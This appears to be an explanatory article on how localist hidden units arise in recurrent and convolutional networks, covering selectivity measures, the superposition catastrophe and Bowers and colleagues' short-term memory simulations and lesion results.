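# Training conditions under which localist units emerge in recurrent and convolutional networks

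## What a localist unit is and how it is counted

A localist unit is a hidden unit in an artificial neural network that responds to one word, letter, object or feature and to nothing else researchers test it on. Such units are uncommon. Hidden units usually respond to many different things, and networks usually represent a word or object as a pattern of activity across many units. Some kinds of training nevertheless seem to produce localist units, and psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out which kinds and why.

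A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units. Input units take in the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighted by the strength of their connections, and turns the total into a number called its activation. A sigmoid unit maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

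Training sets the connection weights, which start at small random values. For each example, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one, and backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can do the task. The programmer decides what the input and output units stand for. In a one-hot output code, for instance, each category has its own output unit. Hidden units have no assigned meanings, so a hidden unit that responds to only one thing is a product of training.

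In a recurrent network, the hidden layer receives its own activations from the previous time step along with the new input. If words arrive one at a time, the state of the layer after the third word depends on all three, which gives the network a short-term memory. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as having 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels that move across the image four pixels at a time. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and in the last few layers every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

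### Localist and distributed, selective and sparse

The standard definitions come from a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart. In a local representation, each entity has one computing element to itself. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland stress that a code is localist or distributed only relative to some set of entities. Their example is a model of reading that has a unit for each letter in each position and, one layer up, a unit for each word. The word *time* activates four letter units. These units are localist with respect to letters, but together they form a distributed code for the word, because each also responds to other words.

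*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) gives a more permissive definition. Under this definition, a model of face recognition is localist if every familiar face has at least one unit that reaches its maximum activation for that face. The unit may also respond less strongly to other faces, so a unit for a great-aunt may respond quite strongly to a grandmother who looks like her. Researchers who study trained networks mostly apply a stricter test to the single unit and no test to the set as a whole. They check whether the unit's activations for one item or category are all separate from its activations for everything else, and then count the units that pass. A network with ten localist units for words can therefore fail Page's definition if the other words in its vocabulary have none.

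A unit can respond to a single item, a class of items or a feature. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, separates these cases with a network that sorts pictures of animals. A unit that responds to one photograph of a cat is selective for an item, but hardly selective for the class of cats. A unit that responds to any animal on grass is selective for the feature "on grass", which is not one of the classes the network learned. Items and classes can be listed in full, so a researcher can test a unit on all of them. Features usually cannot, so a unit that fails every test may still respond to a feature nobody thought of.

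Selectivity is how narrowly one unit responds across items, while sparsity is how few units respond to one item. The two are easy to confuse, so the invented code below shows the difference (1 means a unit is active, 0 means it is inactive).

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 |
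| boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |
| fern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/6 |
| drum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/6 |
| coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Share of items** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | |

Units 1, 2 and 3 are as selective as a unit can be, since each responds to *lamp* alone. Yet *lamp* has the least sparse code in the table, with half of all units active. *Coin* has a very sparse code, but its only active unit also responds to *boat* and *fern*. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, point out that selectivity and sparseness can each occur without the other, and that conflating them has led researchers into conceptual confusion. Averages do not help to separate the two, because the mean of the right-hand column and the mean of the bottom row both count the same ten 1s in thirty cells, so both are one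 third.

Even perfect selectivity does not show that a network relies on a unit. Martin reproduces a ten-by-ten table by Földiák (2009) in which one unit responds to a single stimulus, while another responds to that stimulus and one more. A network with this code could rely on the selective unit, the broader one or both, depending on the weights of their outgoing connections. A researcher can test this by lesioning a unit, that is, silencing it after training and seeing which responses fail.

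### The superposition catastrophe

A distributed code works well as long as the network has to represent only one thing at a time. In the table above, *boat*, *fern* and *drum* all have different patterns. But activating any two of them together turns on the same units, 4, 5 and 6, so the two words can't be identified from the blend. This loss of information is called the superposition catastrophe.

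Martin retells the classic illustration from Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), in which a network has four hidden units. One is active when a triangle is present, one when a square is present, one when a shape is in the upper half of the visual field and one when a shape is in the lower half.

| Scene | Triangle | Square | Upper | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle above | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
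| Square below | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Triangle above and square below** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle below | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Square above and triangle below** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When one shape is in view, the four units identify and locate it. When two are in view, a triangle over a square produces the same activity as a square over a triangle. Every unit in this network is localist with respect to a shape or a position, so localist units do not prevent this ambiguity by themselves. They help only if each one represents the whole combination of features that must be kept together. Four units, one each for "triangle above", "triangle below", "square above" and "square below", would remove the ambiguity.

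That remedy can require many more units. Representing *s* shapes and *p* positions separately takes *s* + *p* units, while representing each combination takes *s* × *p*. With two shapes and two positions, both schemes need four units, but with ten of each, separate units number 20 and combination units number 100. The same is true of words built from letters. Ten possible first consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants take 30 letter units and make 1,000 words. If the units for b, c, a, o, n and t are all active at once, the pair of words could be *ban* and *cot*, *bat* and *con*, *bon* and *cat*, or *bot* and *can*. Having a unit for each word removes this ambiguity but requires 1,000 units.

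Whole items can also have dedicated units, without reference to their parts. A University of Bristol news report on research into the catastrophe gives the example of one unit for each of three names, including MONICA and JOEY. All three units can be active together without ambiguity. This scheme needs one unit per item, so 300 words need 300 units. Nine units that are either on or off can form 511 different patterns, more than enough to tell the same words apart one at a time.

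How serious the problem is depends on the code and on how many items are active at once. If activations can add up, *boat* plus *fern* doubles the input to unit 4 and *boat* plus *drum* doubles the input to unit 5, so the blends differ. A sigmoid unit may flatten that difference because its output cannot exceed 1, and adding does not help in Rosenblatt's network because each unit receives exactly one contribution in both scenes. The number of blends to keep apart also grows quickly with the number of items. A vocabulary of 30 words yields 4,060 sets of three words and just over two million sets of seven. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that this is why some neurons in the brain and some units in recurrent networks respond so selectively. Selective codes can be active together in short-term memory without forming the ambiguous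 blends that non-selective codes often produce.

Feature superposition is a later and different idea. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), it means that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them directions in activation space that are almost at right angles. When a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important ones if all features were often active, and stored more if each was rarely active. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Rosenblatt's network has four features and four units, so it has no feature superposition, yet it still suffers the catastrophe. The two ideas are related in that overlapping directions cause less interference when features seldom occur together, which is also when blends are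 rare. A unit that responds to several things is not proof of feature superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, lists other causes, such as features at exact right angles to each other that do not line up with the units.

### Five scores for one unit

The simplest way to judge whether a unit is localist is to plot its activations in a jitterplot, where each point is an item. A point's horizontal position shows the unit's activation for that item, and its vertical position is arbitrary and only keeps points from overlapping. If the unit is localist, the items of one kind form a cluster separated by a gap from all the others.

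Berkeley and colleagues drew such plots in 1995 for a network with ten hidden units trained on logic problems, and the activations fell into bands. In one unit, whose plot Martin reproduces, problems with IF...THEN, NOT BOTH...AND and OR fell into separate bands, while the problems at zero had nothing in common. A score that compares one class with all the rest would register this unit as selective for OR and miss the other bands. The network's units had an unusual activation function that responds only to a narrow range of inputs, but Berkeley and Gunay reported similar bands in sigmoid units in 2004.

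Scores are still necessary because nobody can inspect thousands of plots. Five are in common use, and a hypothetical unit shows how much they can differ. The ten pictures presented to it are listed here in order of activation.

| Picture | cat 1 | cat 2 | dog 1 | cat 3 | cat 4 | mouse 1 | dog 2 | dog 3 | mouse 2 | mouse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | .9 | .8 | .6 | .5 | .4 | .1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

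Let A be the activations for the class in question, here the cats, and not-A the activations for all other pictures.

| Measure | Formula | Score for cats |
|---|---|---|
| B-sel | min(A) − max(not-A); 0 if the two overlap | 0 |
| Precision | members of the class among the *k* most activating items ÷ *k* | 1.00 for *k* = 2; .75 for *k* = 4 |
| CCMAS | (mean(A) − mean(not-A)) ÷ (mean(A) + mean(not-A)) | .70 |
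| Maximum informedness | highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold | .83 |
| Recall at perfect precision | members of the class above every item of not-A ÷ size of the class | .50 |

B-sel, which Bowers and colleagues introduced in 2014, measures the gap in activation between a class and everything else. For an ON unit, which is selectively active for a class, the gap runs from the most active item outside the class up to the least active member of the class. If the least active cat is at .4 and the most active other picture, a dog, is at .6, the ranges overlap and the score is zero. For an OFF unit, which is selectively inactive for a class, the gap runs from the most active member of the class up to the least active item outside it. The original version scored these gaps as negative, while Martin scores them as positive.

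Precision depends only on the *k* most activating images. The top two are both cats, so precision is 1 when *k* is 2, but it falls to .75 when *k* is 4 because one of the top four is a dog. The choice of *k* therefore matters a good deal. Gale and colleagues use the 60 most activating images, following Zhou and colleagues (2015), who called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images shared an object. Martin sets *k* to the size of the class, which is a harder test when the class has a thousand members.

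Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) is the difference between a unit's average activation for one class and its average for everything else, divided by the sum of the two averages. The unit averages .65 for the cats and .117 for the other pictures, so its score is .533 ÷ .767, or .70. A score of .33 means the average for the class is twice the average for the rest, and a score of .5 means it is three times as high.

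Maximum informedness measures how well a unit detects a class at its best threshold. It is recall (the share of the class above the threshold) plus specificity (the share of all other items below it) minus 1. With the threshold at .25, all four cats lie above and five of the six other pictures lie below, which gives 1 + .83 − 1 = .83. At .7, none of the other pictures lie above the threshold, but two cats fall below it, so the value drops to .5. Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class above the threshold when no other item is. Here it is two out of four, because two cats activate the unit more than the highest-scoring dog does.

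The same unit can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Suppose the dog that activated the unit at .6 had activated it at only .1. Recall at perfect precision, maximum informedness and both versions of precision would all become 1, CCMAS would rise to .90, and B-sel would rise to .3. Gale and colleagues define a unit as localist if its activations for one class are higher than all others, with no overlap, so this unit would qualify. It would not meet the 2014 standard, which required a B-sel above .5, but it would qualify in the next study by Bowers and colleagues, which lowered the threshold to .1. Counts of localist units from different papers are comparable only if the papers use comparable thresholds. In networks whose activations have no upper limit, a gap of .3 means little until the activations are rescaled to a common range.

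Each score can mislead in its own way. Gale and colleagues showed this for CCMAS with hypothetical units. In one example, only a single picture from a class of 100 activates the unit. The average activation for all other classes is zero, so CCMAS reaches its maximum of 1, although the unit misses the other 99 members of the class and its recall at perfect precision is .01. In another, every picture activates the unit strongly, but activations for one class are always .1 higher than for the rest. CCMAS is only .06, even though the unit separates that class completely from the others.

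Maximum informedness can overstate a unit's selectivity when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, a unit with a specificity of .99 produces 9,990 false alarms from the other 999,000 images and at most 1,000 hits. Real image classifiers contain units like this. B-sel is too strict, because a single image from another class can reduce it to zero, the same score it gives a unit with no class preference. When Martin compared B-sel, precision, CCMAS and maximum informedness on small networks, all four clustered at the bottom or top of their ranges. For finding localist units, B-sel and recall at perfect precision are the safest measures, because neither can be high when the class overlaps heavily with the rest.

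Two conventions affect every count. Researchers compute a unit's score for each class and label the unit with the highest-scoring one, so a unit "selective for cats" may be nearly as selective for something else. Both Gale and colleagues and Martin use only items the network answers correctly, reasoning that activations behind wrong answers provide little evidence of how it solves the task.

### The dispute over localist codes

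Interest in such units comes from an old argument in psychology about how minds and brains store knowledge. Parallel distributed processing (PDP), a school that models cognition with trained networks, took shape in the 1980s around Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton. Its researchers expected hidden layers to represent words and objects as distributed patterns, and early evidence supported this. Martin reports that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues trained a network to map the spellings of 20 words to their meanings, then removed hidden units one at a time. Each removal made the network fail on several words, whereas a network with one dedicated unit per word would have failed on only one word.

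Distributed codes were also attractive in theory because they give similar items overlapping patterns, so what a network learns about one item carries over to others, including items it was not trained on. Bowers and colleagues summarise a theory of the brain that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly built on this point in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus uses sparse, selective codes to learn new things fast without overwriting old ones, while the cortex uses distributed codes to generalise.

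Mike Page in 2000 and Jeffrey Bowers in 2009 defended localist units. Page did not reject distributed codes, but claimed that models of spoken word recognition, for example, do better when they include units for words. The prevailing view was that such units were unnecessary and undesirable, partly because backpropagation did not normally produce them. Bowers went further and argued that neurons with highly selective responses make localist codes plausible for the brain. Bowers added that if PDP models turned out to learn sparse or local codes, a core assumption of the PDP school would be false.

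Plaut and McClelland denied that PDP had ever made that assumption. They wrote that PDP takes "no specific stance" on how many units should be active for an entity and leaves the code to training. They expected activity to be dense in tasks where similar inputs call for similar outputs, and sparser in tasks where they do not, such as recognising words and faces, to avoid interference. On this reading, a localist unit in a trained network would be one extreme of a range and would not refute PDP. The interesting question would be which tasks lead a network to develop such units.

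Recordings from brains could not settle whether neural codes are localist or distributed. Plaut and McClelland cite a study that found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one face out of 27. The neuron might have responded to many other faces it was not shown, and proving that it responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Evidence for distributed codes was no more conclusive. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 neurons in macaques and found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They concluded that the code was distributed, since with one neuron per face the number should grow only linearly. Page replied that a neuron for one face also responds, more weakly, to similar faces, and so carries information about them. A simulated localist network given 110 face images reproduced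 the pattern in the monkey data.

Artificial networks avoid the sampling problem because a researcher can record every unit's response to every item in the training set. Researchers can also run experiments to test why localist units arise. If they arise because a network has to keep several things active at once, a recurrent network should develop them when it learns to recall lists of words, but not when it learns the words one at a time.

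## Recalling several words at once: the 2014 experiment

Jeffrey Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis tested this prediction in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*. They adapted Botvinick and Plaut's network model of human short-term memory, described in *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006). The network receives a list of letters one at a time and must then reproduce them in the same order. It has an input unit and an output unit for each letter, plus one input unit that cues recall and one output unit that marks the end of the list. Its 200 recurrent hidden units hold all the letters at once. As Bowers and colleagues note, Botvinick and Plaut found evidence that these hidden units used a distributed code, so holding several items at once does not always seem to produce localist units.

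In the 2014 version the items were words, and the network could report them in any order.

### The task

Each word had an opening consonant, a vowel and a final consonant, like *ban* and *cot* in the earlier example. There were 30 letters, which could form 1,000 words. Some vowels were pairs of letters, such as *ea* and *ou*, and each pair counted as one letter. The researchers used 30 words in their first simulation and 300 in their second. They trained separate networks on lists of one, three, five and seven words, and no word appeared twice in a list.

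Suppose the list is *gus*, *diq*, *jeax*. The input units receive the pattern for one word at each time step, and the 200 hidden units combine it with their own previous activations. After *jeax*, an extra input unit signals the end of the list. The output units for *gus*, *diq* and *jeax* should then switch on together, while the others stay off. Each word has its own output unit, so there are 30 output units in the first simulation and 300 in the second.

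In symbols, the activations of the hidden layer at step *t* are

*h*ₜ = σ(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

where *x*ₜ is the input pattern, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state of the hidden layer, *W* and *U* are the connection weights from each of these, *b* is a constant for each unit, and σ is the sigmoid function. By the end of the list, all that remains of *gus* is its effect on these 200 numbers, which *diq* and *jeax* have affected too. Each output unit adds up the 200 numbers using its own weights. For the *gus* unit to work, the total has to be high for every list that contains *gus* and low for every list that does not.

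The researchers also varied how much the words overlapped at the input, using three codes.

| Input code | Active input units per word (out of 30) | Active units that *ban* and *bop* share |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per word | 1 | 0 |
| One unit per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Three units per letter | 9 | 5 |

In the third code, different letters can share units, so even words with no letter in common can overlap. For example, if *n* activates units 21, 22 and 23, *p* activates units 22, 23 and 24. *Ban* and *bop* then share three units because both begin with *b*, and two more because *n* and *p* overlap. The first simulation compared all three codes, and the second used only the third.

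The networks learned by backpropagation through time, which traces the output error back through every step of the list. The weights changed after each list. Training lasted a million lists with the small vocabulary and 20 million with the large one.

After training, the researchers presented single words and recorded every hidden unit's activation. Their counts of localist units therefore describe how units respond to one word, or to the first word of a longer list. They scored each unit with B-sel, using the threshold of .5 for a localist unit. In the large vocabulary, each letter occurs in 30 words, so a localist unit for a letter had to separate all 30 from the other 270.

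### The counts

With 30 words, all the networks reached 100% accuracy, whatever the list length and input code. Localist word units became more common as the lists grew longer, under all three codes. They were also more common when the input patterns overlapped more. They were most common in networks that learned lists of seven words with three input units per letter. Across 100 such networks, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit.

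Some of these units were very selective. One had a score of .9 for *gus*, and an OFF unit had a score of −.89 for *gaax*. A word could have more than one localist unit, so the number of localist units can differ from the number of words that have one. In one network, *jeax* and *joun* each had two. A unit with a score of .49 for *diq* was just below the threshold and did not count.

According to the University of Bristol's press release *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), each unit in networks that learned single words responded to many words. On a web page about the research, Bowers stresses that selective units appeared only in networks that had to code several words at the same time.

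The second simulation produced no localist word units, but some of its hidden units were localist for letters. One of these had a score of .8 for *n*. The letter counts below are averages over five networks.

| Words per list | Accuracy | Localist word units | Localist letter units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 0 | 28 |
| 7 | about 20% | 0 | 28 |

Varying list length tests the prediction most directly, because the network has to hold more words while the vocabulary, the number of hidden units and the output code stay the same. But longer lists also make the task harder and give the network more practice with each word. A million lists of seven contain seven million words, so a network trained on them processes each word seven times as often as one trained on a million single words. Comparing such networks with ones trained on seven million single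 words would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of holding several words at once.

The effect of input overlap fits the researchers' explanation better than it fits an effect of practice alone, because the networks processed the same number of words with all three codes. If two words have similar input patterns, the hidden layer has to do more to separate them. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, therefore tried denser and more similar inputs in networks that handled one item at a time. They found no localist units, which suggests that input overlap is not enough by itself to produce them.

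Localist units were also not necessary for every word. In the condition with the most localist word units, about nine of the 30 words had none, yet the networks recalled lists perfectly. Some of those words may have had units just below the threshold, like the one for *diq*, but the network must still have identified these words from less selective responses. Similarly, with the large vocabulary, accuracy on lists of three was 95% with an average of only six localist letter units.

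Having many localist units did not guarantee good recall either. Networks trained on lists of five and seven words had the same average number of letter units, but accuracy was 80% for one group and about 20% for the other. The number of units may have been near its limit because there were only 30 letters, although one network had two units for the letter *a*.

### How many lists there are

The researchers' explanation is that localist units prevent ambiguous blends. One way to judge how strong this pressure is would be to count the lists that a network has to tell apart. Order does not matter, so the number of different lists of *k* words from a vocabulary of *n* is

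*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)

For three words out of 30, this is (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1), or 4,060. All six orders of the same three words count as one list because they require the same answer. Counting each order separately would give 24,360. The table also gives the size of each number in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so 12 bits can distinguish 2¹², or 4,096, lists.

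| Words per list | Lists from 30 words | Bits | Lists from 300 words | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 300 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 12 | 4.5 million | 22 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 17 | 19.6 billion | 34 |
| 7 | 2.04 million | 21 | 40.4 trillion | 45 |

Training on a million seven-word lists covers less than half of the 2.04 million possible lists, so the network could not rely on learning each list separately. It had to learn something about each word that would still work when the word appeared in a new combination with six others. A localist unit for the word is one solution, because the word's output unit can respond to that unit and ignore the rest of the layer.

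But the number of lists does not predict the number of localist units very well. All three input codes had the same number of lists, yet they led to different numbers of units. With the large vocabulary, the number of lists grows about 2,000-fold between lists of five words and lists of seven, while the average number of letter units stays at 28. Lists of three words from the large vocabulary also outnumber lists of seven from the small one, but they produced only six letter units. This last comparison is loose because the two vocabularies led to different kinds of localist unit.

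The hidden layer also has enough capacity, at least in theory. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) shows that networks that store several items by adding random distributed patterns together can hold about half a bit of recoverable information per unit. At that rate, 200 units could hold about 100 bits, more than twice the 45 bits needed for the hardest condition. The result applies to networks with mathematically designed weights, and backpropagation may not find an equally good solution. But the result means that a large number of possible lists does not by itself require localist units.

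### When blends become ambiguous

How the patterns combine matters more. If activations add up, 30 words need not cause any ambiguity in a layer of 200 units. Thirty random patterns of that length are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Each output unit can then have weights that detect its own word and exactly cancel the other 29, even if every word activates half the layer. This no longer works for 300 words, because at most 200 patterns over 200 units can be linearly independent.

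The activations of sigmoid units do not simply add, however, because they level off near 1. As an extreme case, suppose every hidden unit is either on or off, each word switches on a random set of units, and a unit that is on stays on until the end of the list. A word cannot have been in the list if any of its units is still off. If all of its units are on, the word may have been in the list, or other words may together have switched on those units. The table gives the chance that the words in a list switch on all the units of a word that was not in it.

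| Words in the list | Each word activates 100 of 200 units | Each word activates 20 of 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 220 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 57 million |
| 7 | nearly 1 in 2 | 1 in 450,000 |

With 100 units per word, three words leave about 25 units off, which is enough to rule out nearly every absent word. Seven words leave only one or two units off, and almost half of the absent words would seem present. So a dense distributed code can work well for short lists and fail for long ones, as the researchers' argument implies.

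In the right-hand column, each word activates 20 units, so each unit responds to three of the 30 words on average. Such a code can be almost free of errors at seven words without containing any localist units. In this simplified layer, holding several words at once favours units that respond to fewer words, but does not require them to respond to only one. Real sigmoid units lie somewhere between simple addition and this all-or-nothing case, and a trained network can use graded activations, which the example leaves out. The 2014 results are consistent with the idea that holding more words favours narrower responses, but ambiguity alone does not easily explain why so many units responded to only one word.

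### Why 300 words led to letter units

The second simulation used 300 words and only 200 hidden units, so the network could not have a separate unit for every word. It could still have developed units for some words, as the small-vocabulary networks did, but the researchers found none.

Each output unit stood for a whole word, and each letter at the input was a pattern over three units that were also part of other letters' patterns. A hidden unit for a letter therefore had to combine several inputs. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 4 from each of the three input units for *n* and a constant of −10. For a word ending in *n*, its total is 12 − 10 = 2, which the sigmoid function converts to an activation of .88. A word ending in *p* activates only two of the three inputs, so the total is 8 − 10 = −2 and the activation is .12. No other final consonant activates more than two of them, so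 the unit has a B-sel of .76 for *n*. To help with a whole list, it would also need a way to keep this information at later steps, such as a strong connection to itself.

The same method could produce a unit for a whole word, with nine inputs instead of three. The difference is probably in how useful each kind of unit is. The small vocabulary has 30 words and 30 letters, so letter units would save no space. Each word also appears in nearly one in four lists of seven. The large vocabulary has ten times as many words as letters, and a given word appears in only about one in 43 lists of seven, while a given letter appears in just over half. A letter unit therefore affects the error far more often during training than a word unit would, and it can help with 30 different words.

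Each letter unit also responds to only a tenth of the vocabulary, so letter units avoid much of the saturation in the example above. Only 30 are needed to cover every letter, which leaves 170 hidden units for other information.

The network needs those other units because letters alone do not identify the words in a list. Three words with no letters in common contain three opening consonants, three vowels and three final consonants, which can form 27 different words. The vocabulary contains 300 of the 1,000 possible words, so it would normally include about seven of the 24 that were not in the list. For seven words with no letters in common, there are 343 combinations, and about 100 of the wrong ones would be in the vocabulary. Other hidden units have to carry information about which letters belong together, and this becomes much harder as the list grows. Bowers and his co-authors likewise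 attributed the low accuracy on lists of seven to the superposition catastrophe, which affected these networks despite their letter units.

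## Recalling words in order, and recalling new words

The networks in the 2014 experiment could only report words from their training vocabulary, because each word had its own output unit. But someone who hears *blip* and *blap* for the first time can usually repeat both. The PDP school attributes this ability to distributed codes. If holding several words at once leads to localist units, though, it is not obvious what kind of code a network will learn when it must also repeat new words.

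Psychologists had already argued about whether recurrent networks could recall new items. In *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* (2009), Bowers, Damian and Davis criticised Botvinick and Plaut's 2006 model of short-term memory. In that model, the code for a letter depends on its place in the list, so an *a* has different patterns in first and third place. They argued that this made recall depend too much on which letters usually follow each other. They also trained a version in which each letter was a pattern over five units, and it failed most of the time on a single new letter. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could then recall the missing one. Bowers and colleagues found that learning 500 of 600 syllables was enough. In *Postscript*, Botvinick and Plaut concluded that the criticism did little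 to challenge their model. Neither side had established whether the successful networks used localist or distributed codes.

### Two vocabularies, single words or lists

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers and colleagues again tested recall of words in order. Their network had 200 sigmoid hidden units, as before, and its words came from the same set of 1,000 three-letter words as in 2014. This time, both the input and the output had one unit per letter. To output *ban*, the network had to activate the units for *b*, *a* and *n* together, then do the same for the next word. The researchers took the three most active output units as the answer, so the network could in principle produce any of the 1,000 words.

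They used vocabularies of 30 and 300 words, and trained networks on either single words or lists. In list training, the list length rose one word at a time from one to nine, then started again at one. This continued until the network recalled lists of six familiar words with 50% accuracy, roughly as well as people do. Single-word training continued until the network made no errors on familiar words, and they later extended it to a million trials. The last column shows the number of hidden units with an absolute B-sel above .1 for a letter.

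| Training | Vocabulary | Trials | Recall of familiar words | Recall of new words | Selective letter units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 20,000, then 1 million | 100% | 59%, then 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 30,000, then 1 million | 100% | 98%, then 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | 3 million | 50% for lists of six | almost none | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | 15 million | 50% for lists of six | nearly as good as familiar words | 33 |

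To find these units, the researchers presented all 1,000 words one at a time and plotted every hidden unit's activations. Three of the four conditions showed no pattern, but after list training with 300 words, the activations of many units fell into two bands. Unit 18, for example, was close to 1 for words with a *k* and close to 0 for the rest. This test was stricter than the one in 2014, because a localist letter unit had to separate 100 words from 900 others, and the network had never seen 700 of the 1,000 words.

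The researchers counted 23 of the 30 letters among the 33 units, but their list of the units includes only 22. Four of the 33 were OFF units. At the 2014 threshold of .5, 14 units remained, each for a different letter, and the most selective scored .99 for *i*. When the researchers repeated every condition five times, list training with 300 words produced an average of 12.4 localist units at .5 and 23.8 at .1, while the other conditions again produced none.

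### Why vocabulary size might matter

Training on only 30 of the 1,000 words cannot be the whole reason the list-trained network failed on new words. The single-word network learned from the same 30 words and recalled most new ones.

Bowers and colleagues took their explanation from Botvinick and Plaut, who had argued that their own network handles ambiguous blends by favouring sequences that were likely in training. Applied to words, this is a lexical bias, so when a blend fits several answers, the network produces the one made of familiar words. The bias improves recall of familiar words but makes new ones harder to recall, because they were never likely in training.

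A rough count shows why this could work with 30 words but not with 300. Suppose the hidden layer retains the nine letters of a three-word list, all different, but not which letters belong together. The letters can form three words in 3! × 3!, or 36, ways, only one of which is correct. If the vocabulary is a random selection of 30 words, the chance that any of the 35 wrong combinations consists entirely of familiar words is less than 1%. With 300 words, an average of one or two wrong combinations do. Choosing familiar words therefore almost always gives the right answer with 30 words but often gives a wrong one with 300.

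According to the researchers, the network with 300 words needed another way to avoid ambiguous blends, and it developed localist letter units. These units removed the need for a lexical bias, so the network could recall new words too. Its good recall of new words would therefore be a side effect of avoiding the blends.

This account does not explain how the network groups letters into words. Letter units alone do not specify the grouping, as was also true in 2014. Other hidden units might represent it, or the letter units might be specific to a position in the list, like the codes in the 2006 model. The recordings cannot distinguish these possibilities, because when a word is presented alone, all its letters belong to the first word. A unit that seems to represent *n* may represent "*n* in the first word". A complete set of such units for nine positions would need 270 units, more than the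 hidden layer has.

The pressure towards localist units should also disappear if the words are never active together. Bowers and colleagues point to other models of short-term memory that store each item in the connection weights and activate only one item at a time. These models can recall new items with distributed codes.

### Checking the earlier networks

If the explanation was right, the networks from the 2009 dispute that could recall new items should have localist units, and the others should have few or none. The researchers retrained three of these networks, recorded from their hidden units, and also analysed the 2006 model.

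| Network | Training lists | Recall of new items | Localist units at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botvinick and Plaut's 2006 model | letters | none | 0 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, letters | up to nine from 25 letters | almost none | 0 |
| Botvinick and Plaut, syllables | up to three from 999 of 1,000 syllables | successful | 18 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, syllables | up to nine from 500 of 600 syllables | similar to familiar syllables | 12 |

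All four results match the prediction, even though the networks differ in size and training. But the two networks that succeeded also had the advantage of using syllables made of letters, each with its own input and output unit, so a new syllable was only a new combination of familiar parts. In the networks that failed, the items were single letters, so a new item had no familiar parts. That difference could explain both why the syllable networks recalled new items and why they developed letter units.

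Across the two syllable networks, the number of localist units did not increase with list length either. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned lists of at most three, and 18 of its 75 hidden units were localist. The other network learned lists of up to nine, and 12 of its 200 units were localist. It also had a smaller vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of list length.

In these experiments, the networks that could recall *lists* containing new items also had localist letter units. Recalling new words does not always require localist units, since the single-word networks did it without any. Bowers (2017) wrote in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* that the 2006 model and related ones solved the superposition catastrophe by learning localist representations. That claim is too broad for the 2006 model, which had no localist units at the .5 threshold.

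### Silencing the letter units

To find out whether the network relied on its letter units, Bowers and colleagues lesioned the 33 selective units one at a time and tested all 1,000 words after each lesion. If the network relies on a letter unit, silencing it should cause failures only on words that contain that letter.

Words without the letter were almost unaffected. With any one of the 29 ON units silenced, the network still recalled at least 99% of them. This is weak evidence because a highly selective ON unit is nearly inactive for those words, so silencing it changes little.

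Words with the letter are more informative. On average, the network failed on 25% of them, but the results varied enormously.

| Unit | Letter | B-sel | Failures on words with the letter | Other selective units for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | *i* | .42 | 100% | 2 |
| 155 | *i* | .99 | 0% | 2 |
| 183 | *f* | .36 | 81% | 0 |
| 121 | *r* | .64 | 45% | 0 |
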